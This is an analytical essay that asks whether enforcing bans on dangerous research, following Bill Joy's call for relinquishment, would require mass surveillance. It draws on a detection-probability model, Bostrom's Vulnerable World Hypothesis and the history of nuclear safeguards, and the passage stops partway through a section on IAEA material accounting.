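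Postrel was equally sure that the inspectors would fail. She pointed out that the authorities could not find a man accused of bombing an abortion clinic who was hiding in the hills of North Carolina, let alone destroy every cocaine facility in Central America. These are failures of ordinary policing in places where nobody searches every basement. They suggest that people would evade a ban under existing levels of surveillance, but they do not show whether people would evade it under the constant surveillance she had just described. To support both charges at once, she needed an example of a state that watched everyone and still missed the offenders.

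Her other example was Iraq, which she thought showed how easily a government could hide forbidden weapons on its own territory despite treaties and inspections. The example was weakened when American investigators found no stockpiles of such weapons after the 2003 invasion. It would not have filled the gap anyway, because in Iraq outsiders suspected a government, whereas Postrel's six billion developers would be private people hiding from their own governments.

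The most concise statement of the double charge is in an article that a subscriber excerpted on the Extropians mailing list on 10 June 2000. *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000) holds that bans on research have no chance of success and would require "the establishment of a global police state even to fail plausibly". It cites the poor results of nuclear controls in Iraq and North Korea, and an act that Britain passed in 1875 because of worries about high explosives. The act barred private experiments in explosives and rocketry, and the article says that, as a result, German missiles bombarded London "rather than the other way around".

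The British example weakens the charge of tyranny. If the act did hold back British rocketry for decades, then a government enforced a ban on research without turning Victorian Britain into a police state. The example does illustrate the danger of a ban that binds only one country. Even on this point, however, the article leaves out the nearly seventy years between the act and the missiles, when many other things affected what Britain and Germany built.

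More took nearly the same position. He wrote that adding coercive enforcement would turn relinquishment from a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia", and that Joy should have admitted that past attacks on knowledge had involved burning books, forbidding people to read dangerous ideas and putting science under state control. Besides calling relinquishment unworkable and immoral, he mentioned in parentheses a third objection, that in practice it would produce authoritarian control and still fail to achieve its purpose. He reserved that argument for a separate response, so his May 2000 article doesn't explain how a government would come to hold such power or why the power would be insufficient.

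George Gilder and Richard Vigilante attacked Joy's essay in the American Spectator in March 2001. Joy had dated his unease about the future to the day in 1998 when he met Kurzweil at Gilder's Telecosm conference. Like Postrel, Gilder and Vigilante quoted the passage in which Joy asked for verification on an unprecedented scale, so they were at least addressing the enforcement he had proposed. More's article and Kurzweil's October 2000 article do not mention that passage.

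### The proposal the critics had in mind

Joy defined relinquishment in terms of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge", but most of these critics answered a broader proposal. In More's reading, it covered genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology, robotics "and all associated fields". Postrel summarised Joy's message as a demand to stop technological research, and wrote of a total ban. Reynolds examined a prohibition on all nanotechnology.

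Joy gave them some grounds for this. At Carnegie Mellon he said that society needed to place some limits on the information individuals can access, which goes well beyond inspecting companies. Reynolds noted reports from October 2000 that Joy had qualified his call for relinquishment. But he also noted a newspaper account from February 2001 that Joy had suggested perhaps science should stop manipulating genes, even if gene therapy might save a child from incurable cancer.

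A narrower proposal would escape several of the objections. If scientists gave up only the construction of self-copying machines, they could continue with the rest of nanotechnology, including its medical uses, and would know enough to develop defences. This would answer Kurzweil's worry that only terrorists would have the expertise. Reynolds thought that a moratorium on specific aspects of nanotechnology might be appropriate one day, as it had been in early biotechnology. He also recommended reasonable regulations and governments willing to police abuses, in a December 2001 article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Finding a rational approach to nanotech opportunities and dangers*.

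Narrowing the ban weakens Postrel's argument less, because the surveillance she described depends on how many people can break the rule, however little it forbids. A narrower ban also worsens Reynolds's problem of definition, since more of the preparatory work becomes legal and inspectors have less time to notice when someone takes the last step.

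## What must be true for the objection to succeed?

Virginia Postrel came closest to a complete argument that a ban would need an oppressive state to enforce it. Joy had supplied its starting point when he wrote that the new dangers would not require large facilities or rare raw materials. Set out in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can build the forbidden technology in a great many ordinary places.
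2. A single undetected success defeats the ban.
3. So the authorities have to watch nearly every one of those places.
4. Watching them all amounts to mass surveillance, with force behind it.
5. That price is unacceptable, so governments should not attempt the ban.

The claim about ordinary places is false if the work depends on a scarce material, machine or skill. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) modelled how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can end it. He counted only those who could both make a weapon and deliver it, so he put the number for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although designs for them are comparatively well known.

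A single undetected violation does not defeat a ban if each violation does limited harm or if other people can contain the damage. Joy himself held defensive technology to the stricter standard that one failure is too many. When he rejected shields, he quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local missile defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles but that an umbrella over a whole country was nonsense. Joy's critics then held his ban to the same standard. But someone can break a ban without causing a catastrophe. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay that disputes the case for worldwide surveillance, argues that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Many more might break a ban for profit or to cure a relative, and most of them might never harm anyone.

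The authorities also do not have to watch every place that could develop the banned technology if they have other ways to prevent or discover cheating. Suppliers may report odd orders, colleagues may report violations, and the fear of a random inspection may deter most people.

Monitoring can be targeted if the people able to do the prohibited work form an identifiable group. Sotos searched a medical database for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.56 million authors' names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more publications. Licensing and auditing those 180,000 people would intrude on their work, but it would not be mass surveillance. The use of force to back up the rules adds little to the objection, since even a hygiene inspector can close a restaurant. Mass surveillance also does not by itself make a government totalitarian.

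Whether the surveillance is unacceptable depends partly on what relinquishment would achieve. In his Extropy Institute article, More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may avert eternal damnation. By the same reasoning, relinquishment is the right choice if it requires little sacrifice and greatly reduces the risk of extinction. More replied that Joy had framed the choice unfairly, because relinquishment would require great sacrifices and its chances of success were "practically zero". Someone who thought the danger grave and the ban likely to work could accept great sacrifices, particularly if tyranny was no less likely without the ban.

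### A model of detection

A simple model shows how much depends on the number of capable places. It is an illustration with invented figures, and none of the critics used it. Suppose that N sites could do the forbidden work, that each has a chance q of cheating, and that inspectors have a chance p of catching any site that cheats. A site becomes an undetected project only if it cheats and the inspectors miss it, which has a probability of q(1 − p). The chance that there is no undetected project anywhere is then

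(1 − q(1 − p))^N

If q is 1 per cent and p is 90 per cent, one site in 1,000 becomes an undetected project on average. The results for different numbers of sites are:

| Capable sites (N) | Expected cheats | Expected undetected projects | Chance of no undetected project | Detection rate (p) needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | about 90% | about 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | about 0.005% | about 99.9% |
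| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | practically zero | about 99.999% |

The inspectors are equally good at catching each cheat in all three cases, but they will probably succeed with 100 sites and have virtually no chance with a million. To restore a 90 per cent chance of success at a million sites, they could miss only one cheat in 100,000 instead of one in ten. They would presumably have to be present almost all the time, so Postrel had a reason to write about constant surveillance.

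A chokepoint works mainly by lowering N. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. With 500 sites, inspectors would need to catch about 98 per cent of cheats. A chokepoint can also raise p, because large or unusual equipment is hard to hide and its makers know how much they have sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, uses chip production figures to put a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden AI cluster. These advantages last only while the equipment is scarce. If cheaper equipment lets people do the same work in an ordinary workshop, N rises again.

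### When the sites are not independent

The formula multiplies the chances for all the sites together, which is correct only if the outcomes at different sites are independent. Suppose instead that inspectors rely on one test, with a 90 per cent chance that it exposes every cheat and a 10 per cent chance that cheats everywhere know a way round it. The inspectors still catch 90 per cent of cheats on average, but the chance that no project among a million sites goes undetected rises from practically zero to about 90 per cent. When the test fails, however, about 10,000 projects escape detection at once.

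Detection methods may also share weaknesses. Five methods that each caught 90 per cent of cheats would together catch 99.999 per cent if their failures were unrelated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining inspections, satellite images, suppliers' records and public information to find undeclared AI clusters, but warns that some methods would struggle with data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. A careful cheat tries to hide from every method, so the five together would probably catch fewer.

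Inspectors can learn from the cheats they catch. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the safety of an AI system, rejects a similar formula for the risk from many AI subsystems, partly because developers would see failed attempts and react. In the most favourable case for a ban, cheats try one at a time, and catching one lets the authorities block the method for everyone else. Only the first attempt then matters, so the chance that no project goes undetected is at least 90 per cent, however many sites there are. With 10,000 cheats, however, many would be working at once, and some might finish before the first arrest.

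The formula also treats all sites as alike. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends the same mathematics to people with different probabilities of ending civilisation, so one person with a hundred times the usual probability counts as about a hundred ordinary people. If one of the 100 sites in the table were certain to cheat, the chance of no undetected project would fall from about 90 to 82 per cent. Inspectors with a small staff should spend more of their time on such a site if they can identify it.

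Finally, the formula counts undetected projects, most of which might be harmless. If one in 1,000 led to disaster, the 1,000 undetected projects expected among a million sites would cause one disaster on average, and the chance of no disaster would be about 37 per cent. That is still poor, but much better than the near-zero chance if every undetected project led to disaster.

### Delay, interruption and deterrence

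The result depends heavily on how long the ban has to last. If each site has a 1 per cent chance of cheating in any one year, a ban covering 100 sites has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a year without an undetected project, but less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through fifty. Permanent prevention is therefore very demanding even with few sites.

Sotos used a model of the same form that counts years, and derived from it the approximation that the median wait for the first disaster is about 0.7 divided by the number expected per year. For undetected projects, this gives seven years with 100 sites and about six hours with a million. A detection rate of 99 per cent would lengthen these waits to seventy years and about two and a half days. A government that wanted only a few years' delay, perhaps to develop a vaccine, could thus accept a much lower detection rate than one that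 wanted to prevent a technology for ever, but only if there were fairly few capable sites. It might gain some extra time if secrecy slowed the projects down.

A violation that takes months gives inspectors several chances to stop it. If each site had a one in five chance of a visit in any month, and inspectors always recognised forbidden work, they would catch 20 per cent of projects that took one month, 93 per cent of those that took a year and 99.5 per cent of those that took two years. They would not need to watch anybody between visits.

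According to Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has based its goals on whether it can detect a diversion of nuclear material within the minimum time needed to make a bomb. Inspectors of the technologies Joy wanted to relinquish might get less warning. He wrote that the last step in proving a technology was large and hard in the Manhattan Project but need not be, and that the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come suddenly. Detection is also useless if nobody can act on it, and an inspector who discovers a virus after its release may be too late.

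Deterrence lowers q, because fewer people will try if they expect inspectors to catch them. With a million sites and 90 per cent detection, deterrence would have to reduce the expected number of cheats from 10,000 to about one to restore a 90 per cent chance that no project goes undetected. Heavy penalties might deter many companies, which have licences and investors to lose, but would do little to deter a fanatic who expects to die anyway. If deterrence stopped all but ten of the cheats, inspectors would still have only about a 35 per cent chance of catching all ten.

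### False alarms

More sensitive detection usually means that more innocent people are flagged. If ten of 100,000 workshops are doing forbidden work, a test that catches 90 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent will flag nine guilty workshops and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. If inspectors used the same test on just 100 workshops, ten of them guilty, about ten alarms in eleven would be real, because a much larger share of the workshops would be guilty.

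To catch the tenth guilty workshop, inspectors might have to lower their threshold for suspicion until they flagged 10 per cent of innocent workshops, and they would then search about 10,000 of them. They could instead apply a second, unrelated test to the workshops that the first one flagged. If it was equally accurate, it would clear all but about ten of the 1,000 innocent workshops, but it would also clear about one of the nine guilty ones. If the ban must never fail, inspectors would find that miss hard to accept and would be under pressure to search more workshops instead.

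*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how the agency's advisers tried to set standards for such choices. They defined goals for the quantity of material that mattered, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 they recommended values for all four as provisional guidelines. For freedom, the false-alarm rate matters at least as much as the detection rate, because it largely determines how many innocent people have to let investigators in.

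### Futile, tyrannical or both

The charge that enforcement would be tyrannical is about the harm it would do, not whether it would work. If a police state enforced a ban successfully, the charge that enforcement would fail would be false, but the charge of tyranny would look stronger.

A critic who claims both that a ban would fail and that it would require totalitarian surveillance has to say which kind of enforcement he means for each claim. With a million capable sites, ordinary inspection might catch 90 per cent of cheats, and the ban would fail. Constant surveillance might catch 99.999 per cent, but people would live under the kind of watch that Postrel described. More may have had ordinary inspection in mind when he called relinquishment unworkable, and constant surveillance when he warned of authoritarian control. Kurzweil's warning that terrorists would carry on the work underground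 also fits ordinary inspection better, because constant surveillance would cover hidden sites too.

The two claims fit together as a dilemma: governments should reject a weak regime because it would fail, and a strong one because it would be oppressive. But the critic has to show that no regime in between would be both effective and tolerable. That is plausible if the work to be policed can be done in a million garages, but much less plausible if it can only be done in 500 large buildings, because inspectors could visit every site often and leave everyone else alone.

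A critic can also claim that constant surveillance would be oppressive and still fail to prevent violations, but then has to explain how anyone would evade it. The best explanation is probably that the state doing the watching may itself break the ban, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. If ten governments ran the inspections, and each had a 1 per cent chance of cheating in laboratories that nobody else could enter, the chance that none of them cheated would be about 90 per cent, however closely they watched their citizens. If each had a 20 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that none did would be about 11 per cent.

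More's remark that six billion people would never agree to relinquishment is about whether governments could adopt a ban, not whether they could enforce one. It is hard to reconcile with his warning about authoritarian control, since a ban that is never adopted would not have to be enforced. The danger would come from governments that tried anyway and built the surveillance before finding out that it did not work.

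Critics of recent proposals have less excuse for being vague about the regime they mean. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, grouped by purpose: finding covert projects, monitoring declared high-risk organisations, checking the use of declared chips, and preventing wider proliferation. Within each group, it ranks them by informally weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy. A critic could pick out the measures he considers oppressive from such a list and say whether he thinks the restrictions would work without them.

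## Did anyone conclude that survival requires mass surveillance?

Virginia Postrel and the critics who agreed with her treated mass surveillance as a reason to reject relinquishment. Some later writers accepted that dangerous knowledge might lead to such surveillance but drew other conclusions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closest to saying that survival requires it. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he said this only of a world where some invention makes mass destruction easy, and he did not recommend building the system he described.

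### Fewer reasons to attack

In *Insanely Destructive Devices*, a column for Wired, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2004) asked whether Joy's critics had been right. He began with an Australian experiment in which scientists added a mail-order gene to mousepox. The altered virus killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and 60 per cent of the vaccinated ones. Nobody knew whether the gene would have the same effect on smallpox, which typically kills 30 per cent of the people it infects. Lessig built a course around such cases with the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who asked the students how a society should protect itself.

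Some students' first reaction was, in Lessig's words, "positively Soviet". They wanted the government to control science, review papers before publication and perhaps monitor communications in general. They also wanted a national shield against viruses and a protective suit for every American. The class soon gave up on these ideas, because someone could easily hide the work in the wilds of Montana, and a government that filtered all research would lose much valuable science along with "the essence of a free society". One student then suggested that a society that cannot control the supply of such weapons should reduce the demand for them by avoiding the causes of rage. Lessig admitted that nobody can reason with "crazies", but he thought governments could give people fewer reasons to become crazy. In his view, American foreign policy since 2000 had done the opposite.

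This remedy requires no surveillance. But it does nothing about accidents, which Joy also feared, and it may do less about malice than one would expect. Bostrom argues that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a future weapon would require. A weapon might let an average person kill a million people or a billion, and Bostrom treats each factor of ten as roughly equally likely.

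Figures of this size could come from a simple calculation. Suppose the number of attackers needed to ruin civilisation is between one and a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. That range covers six factors of ten, and halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of a factor of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers therefore lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.3/6, or five percentage points. If the range is only one to a thousand, the reduction is about ten points.

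### More surveillance, with no guarantee

In *Our final hour*, published in Britain as *Our Final Century*, Rees (2003) was more willing to accept surveillance. Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the chance of a setback to civilisation as bad as a nuclear war during the century at 50 per cent. Biology alarmed him most. According to The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, he had bet $1,000 that a release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. The reviewer found only two remedies in the book: reducing the gap between rich and poor, which resembles Lessig's remedy, and tolerating surveillance of a kind that only police states had previously imposed. In another review, *Our Final Century*, Campbell (2003) also took intrusive surveillance to be Rees's main suggestion and thought he seemed "ready to contemplate" the loss of freedom.

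Rees did not think restricting research would solve the problem. He told an interviewer in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that scientists cannot predict how others will apply their work, and that the same discovery has benign and harmful uses, so nobody can avoid the risks without losing the benefits. He also expected worldwide enforcement to be very hard, and in an interview excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Will humanity survive this century?* he compared it to enforcing drug and tax laws globally, which he called hopeless.

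Like Joy, Rees thought biology was harder to police than nuclear weapons. He told the Academy of Achievement that a dangerous genetic modification takes only modest equipment, which many university laboratories have. He wanted surveillance to reduce the risk but said he did not know how to eliminate it. On this view, people would give up privacy for only partial protection. That may still be worthwhile, but Rees did not estimate how much protection they would get.

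The American judge Richard Posner reached a similar position through cost-benefit analysis in Catastrophe: Risk and Response (2004). He weighed civil liberties against safety, so a government may reasonably restrict them more as the danger grows. But this approach sets no upper limit on the restrictions. If the danger is human extinction, even a small reduction in its probability could justify a great deal of policing, and nobody can measure that probability well.

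### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

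Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion without plutonium or enriched uranium, using only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The American government might have closed every university physics department, but students shut out of their field would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. It might instead have confiscated glass and batteries. Bostrom expects enforcement would have involved paid informants, frequent raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and perhaps execution on the spot. Even in this scenario, which he calls optimistic, many cities would have been destroyed.

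The vulnerable world hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. The default condition has three features:

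- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

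He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance of the public would help with them to very different degrees.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | Value of watching the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | High, if police can stop attackers in time |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Unclear, and possibly harmful |
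| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people gain from actions that each do slight damage | Usually low, because governments can punish polluters afterwards |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | A hidden risk in work that even well-coordinated people would approve | Low, because nobody is trying to evade a rule |

Whether a technology makes the world vulnerable under type 1 depends on how easily people could use it to cause destruction and how much they could cause. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive and the world might not count as vulnerable, but it would if the same team could make a virus that killed billions. Bostrom places a race to build superintelligent machines under type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing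 to a less careful rival. The case for watching everyone therefore comes almost entirely from type 1.

### Relinquishment or policing

Bostrom calls technological relinquishment in its general form "exceedingly unpromising". He defines technology broadly enough to include scientific ideas, institutions and even ideologies, so a complete stop would end nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Like Kurzweil's argument about Brave New World, Bostrom's objection applies to a far broader ban than Joy proposed.

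He does favour fine-grained relinquishment, such as discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, since a method that uses less energy or a smaller plant would make bombs easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. More generally, he wants people to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. This can gain time, but it does not solve the problem if destruction stays easier than defence.

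The remaining measures against a lasting type 1 vulnerability also look inadequate to Bostrom. Censors cannot stop other people from making the same discovery. Restricting materials fails if the ingredients are already everywhere, and deterrence fails against people willing to die. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the world has several thousand of them. He concludes that states would need "extremely effective preventive policing", and that some threats would also require a global authority able to make every state provide it.

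Bostrom presents such policing as a way to make continued research safe. This almost reverses the objection to Joy, which was that giving up a technology would require mass surveillance. In Bostrom's account, continuing to develop technology in general may require it, because nobody knows which invention will be the black ball, and the authorities cannot pick a chokepoint to watch for a danger they have not identified.

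Where they can identify it, he recommends targeted monitoring. For biology, he suggests background checks in certain laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and a small number of closely monitored companies that would make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. He regards these measures as partial protection against a limited set of threats.

### The high-tech panopticon

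Bostrom illustrates what intensive surveillance could look like with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which a guard could see every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and algorithms classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If the algorithms detect something suspicious, they send the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to give a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces.

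The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Algorithms and human supervisors also watch the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways someone could use such a system.

Bostrom writes that if the annual cost fell to around $140 per person, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output. The $140 is not an estimate of what the tags would cost today. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which is below 1 per cent of world output at purchasing power parity (which allows for lower prices in poor countries) and slightly above it at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes.

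The cost of officers would depend on the number of false alarms. If there were one per person per year and each took five minutes to handle, the stations would need about 360,000 full-time staff, which is manageable. With one per person per day, they would need some 130 million, and spending the entire budget on staff would provide about $8,000 for each of them and leave nothing for the tags.

Bostrom also considers cruder measures. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A partial panopticon might replace such detention by making only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. This monitoring would be targeted in form, but if the grounds for concern were weak, most of the people tagged would be harmless.

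The most contentious step in his argument concerns timing. A blogger might explain how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving governments only hours or days to respond. They could not build and test a panopticon in that time, so they would need to have the capability already, perhaps on standby. If this is right, a society that waits for a specific danger before accepting mass surveillance might accept it too late. But it also means that people would bear some of the system's burdens whether or not a black ball exists.

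### Is the hypothesis true, and would the system work?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, responded to Bostrom's idea before the journal published it. He doubted that technology is making scenarios like "easy nukes" more likely, and he warned against relying too much on governance. Others have questioned whether many people want to cause a global catastrophe.

Bostrom offers a partial reply. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. As evidence of motive, he points out that the terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He also argues that, for almost any act, a large enough population will include somebody who wants to commit it. This shows that the residual is probably not empty, but it does not show that its members would be competent,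 and it does little to establish how likely a black ball is to exist.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković takes the hypothesis seriously but proposes mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance. With a good map, governments could restrict a few known lines of work and leave the rest alone, which would weaken the case for watching everybody. But the apocalyptic residual might also use such a map to find dangerous technologies.

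Bostrom says the success of surveillance would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparation is, and whether officers can distinguish it from activity that society wants to allow. The tags would work well against someone assembling glass, metal and a battery in a forbidden arrangement, but much less well against a virologist whose work on a weapon looks the same as work on a vaccine. Because the same algorithms would monitor everyone, a trick that evaded them once might work everywhere. Bostrom thinks it plausible that states could already stabilise a considerable part of the type 1 range by making full use of existing technology, but he cites no trial of such a system.

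The tags would not restrain governments either. He acknowledges that stronger social control may have worsened past wars between states by making it easier to tax, conscript and persuade people. He wants global governance to handle conflicts between states, but if global governance failed, the same surveillance could strengthen the governments most likely to start a war.

### Misuse and concentrated power

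Bostrom says he will write "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because they are well known, not because he thinks them weak. He later lists several. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people guarded and conventional. Even a well-intentioned system could have design flaws that appear only after years of normal use, or inspire copies elsewhere without the same safeguards.

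Bostrom also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the authorities could switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might follow the law scrupulously for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could abuse them. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one is risky even if nobody intends to abuse it.

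His main safeguard is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, and each official sees only the information a particular decision requires. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one in a crisis, and that some increase in the risk might be worth accepting anyway. The first claim assumes that no one would take over the careful project's cameras in a crisis.

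He also replies that the hypothesis supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. This limits what the argument can justify, but a camera that can detect a bomb can also detect a political meeting. Courts, elections and the technical design would have to enforce the limit, and a determined government might change all three.

The concentration of power would be worldwide. If a single malicious act could kill billions, Bostrom argues, it would be unacceptable for any state to leave its citizens unmonitored, even one whose constitution protects privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists. For the purposes of his hypothesis, he would accept a dominant superpower that imposed the necessary measures on everyone else. He concedes that a captured world government might never allow experiments with alternatives. The economist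 Bryan Caplan has counted lasting totalitarian rule as a global catastrophe in itself. Bostrom does not judge how these dangers compare with the danger of devastation.

In Life 3.0 (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve scenarios for the distant future. One of them, which he named after Orwell's 1984, is a surveillance state run by humans that permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. This is much closer to what Joy's critics feared than Bostrom's panopticon is, because the state uses surveillance to enforce relinquishment. But Tegmark offered it as one possibility to compare with the others, and did not claim that survival required it.

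### Surveillance in both directions

The science-fiction writer David Brin, in *The Transparent Society* (1998), had asked a different question: "Who will ultimately control the cameras?" He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can see them and also look in on the police. Brin called the second arrangement reciprocal transparency and argued that people are less likely to snoop if others may catch them. An essay in Salon (2004) similarly predicted that surveillance technology would be the main force against tyranny, and remarked that none of the technology's opponents had shown how to stop its spread.

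Brin agrees with the critics about surveillance from above, and wrote in *brave citizenship beats scorched earth* (2014) that one-way watching by powerful elites would be intolerable. Brin (2016) gave Estonia as a partial example of the alternative. He said that citizens there could supervise and comment on public officials in real time, including those who run the state's computer systems, except in sensitive matters such as defence and current police investigations. These exceptions weaken the example here, because a search for people preparing mass destruction would fall under both.

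In *Privacy and Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects reciprocal transparency as a solution because it ignores differences in power. If a police officer and a citizen learn each other's secrets, the officer can arrest the citizen, but the citizen can usually do little more than complain. Brin could answer that a complaint matters if a newspaper, a court or the voters take it up, but a totalitarian government would already have disabled the institutions this requires.

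In a footnote, Bostrom gives citizens a small oversight role. The system might send an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen people and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it warrants investigation. This would stop officers from acting on their suspicions alone, though citizens would still be watching one another and not the government. If knowledge alone is enough for mass destruction, full openness would also be dangerous, since anyone allowed to watch a laboratory working on a lethal virus could learn how to make it.

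## How were past technology bans policed without mass surveillance?

Since 1945 governments have restricted several dangerous technologies with almost no surveillance of ordinary people. Inspectors usually monitored a scarce material or a particular kind of industrial plant. Where the forbidden activity left traces in the ground or the air, they could sometimes detect it without entering a site. The first detailed scheme of this kind, from March 1946, began by rejecting a ban on knowledge for much the same reasons that Joy's critics gave later.

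A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board considered a suggestion to bury the whole field and outlaw further inquiry. It wrote that enforcing this with "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" would overwhelm human endurance and "provide no security". It added that attempts to bar the spirit of inquiry had led to "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars". More and Postrel made both objections 54 years later.

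The consultants also rejected a compromise in which each country would run its own atomic plants and foreign inspectors would check that nobody made bombs. Peaceful and military work share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to judge intentions. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cites an estimate that a single uranium-enriching diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and track where scientists, technologists and probably students were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would take a job that was only policing, and thought that inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognise new ways of cheating.

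*Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own and run everything "intrinsically dangerous". This covered uranium mines, enrichment plants, reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, with little inspection. The official letter accompanying the report praised the plan for leaving as much freedom as possible to national and private research.

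The arrangement would have made cheating much easier to recognise. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to find out what the uranium is for. If only the authority may mine it, the opening of a mine by anyone else is in itself what *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls a "red light". Joy wrote that verification is as hard as telling forbidden work from legitimate work, and the plan would have made the two easier to tell apart. Unlike a simple ban on mining, it would also have preserved nuclear power and medical isotopes, in the authority's hands or under its licence.

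The plan for controlling atomic energy depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and on its occurring in high concentrations only under special geological conditions. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. It did not claim to have found a permanent solution, and sought only one with a reasonable prospect of lasting a decade or two.

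*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and it did. The report classed power reactors as fairly safe if their fuel was "denatured", or mixed with material that made it unsuitable for bombs. It estimated that diverting the fuel from one such reactor might take two or three years to yield a few weapons. This was too optimistic for plutonium, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made from the kind of plutonium that power reactors produce.

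No government ever tried the plan. The Soviet Union rejected a revised version, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations. The system countries eventually adopted was much closer to the compromise that Lilienthal's board had thought hopeless.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, five countries may keep nuclear weapons and the other members promise not to build any. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the promise through what it calls safeguards. A country first declares all its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. The plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and at intervals its staff measure the stock and calculate

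material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

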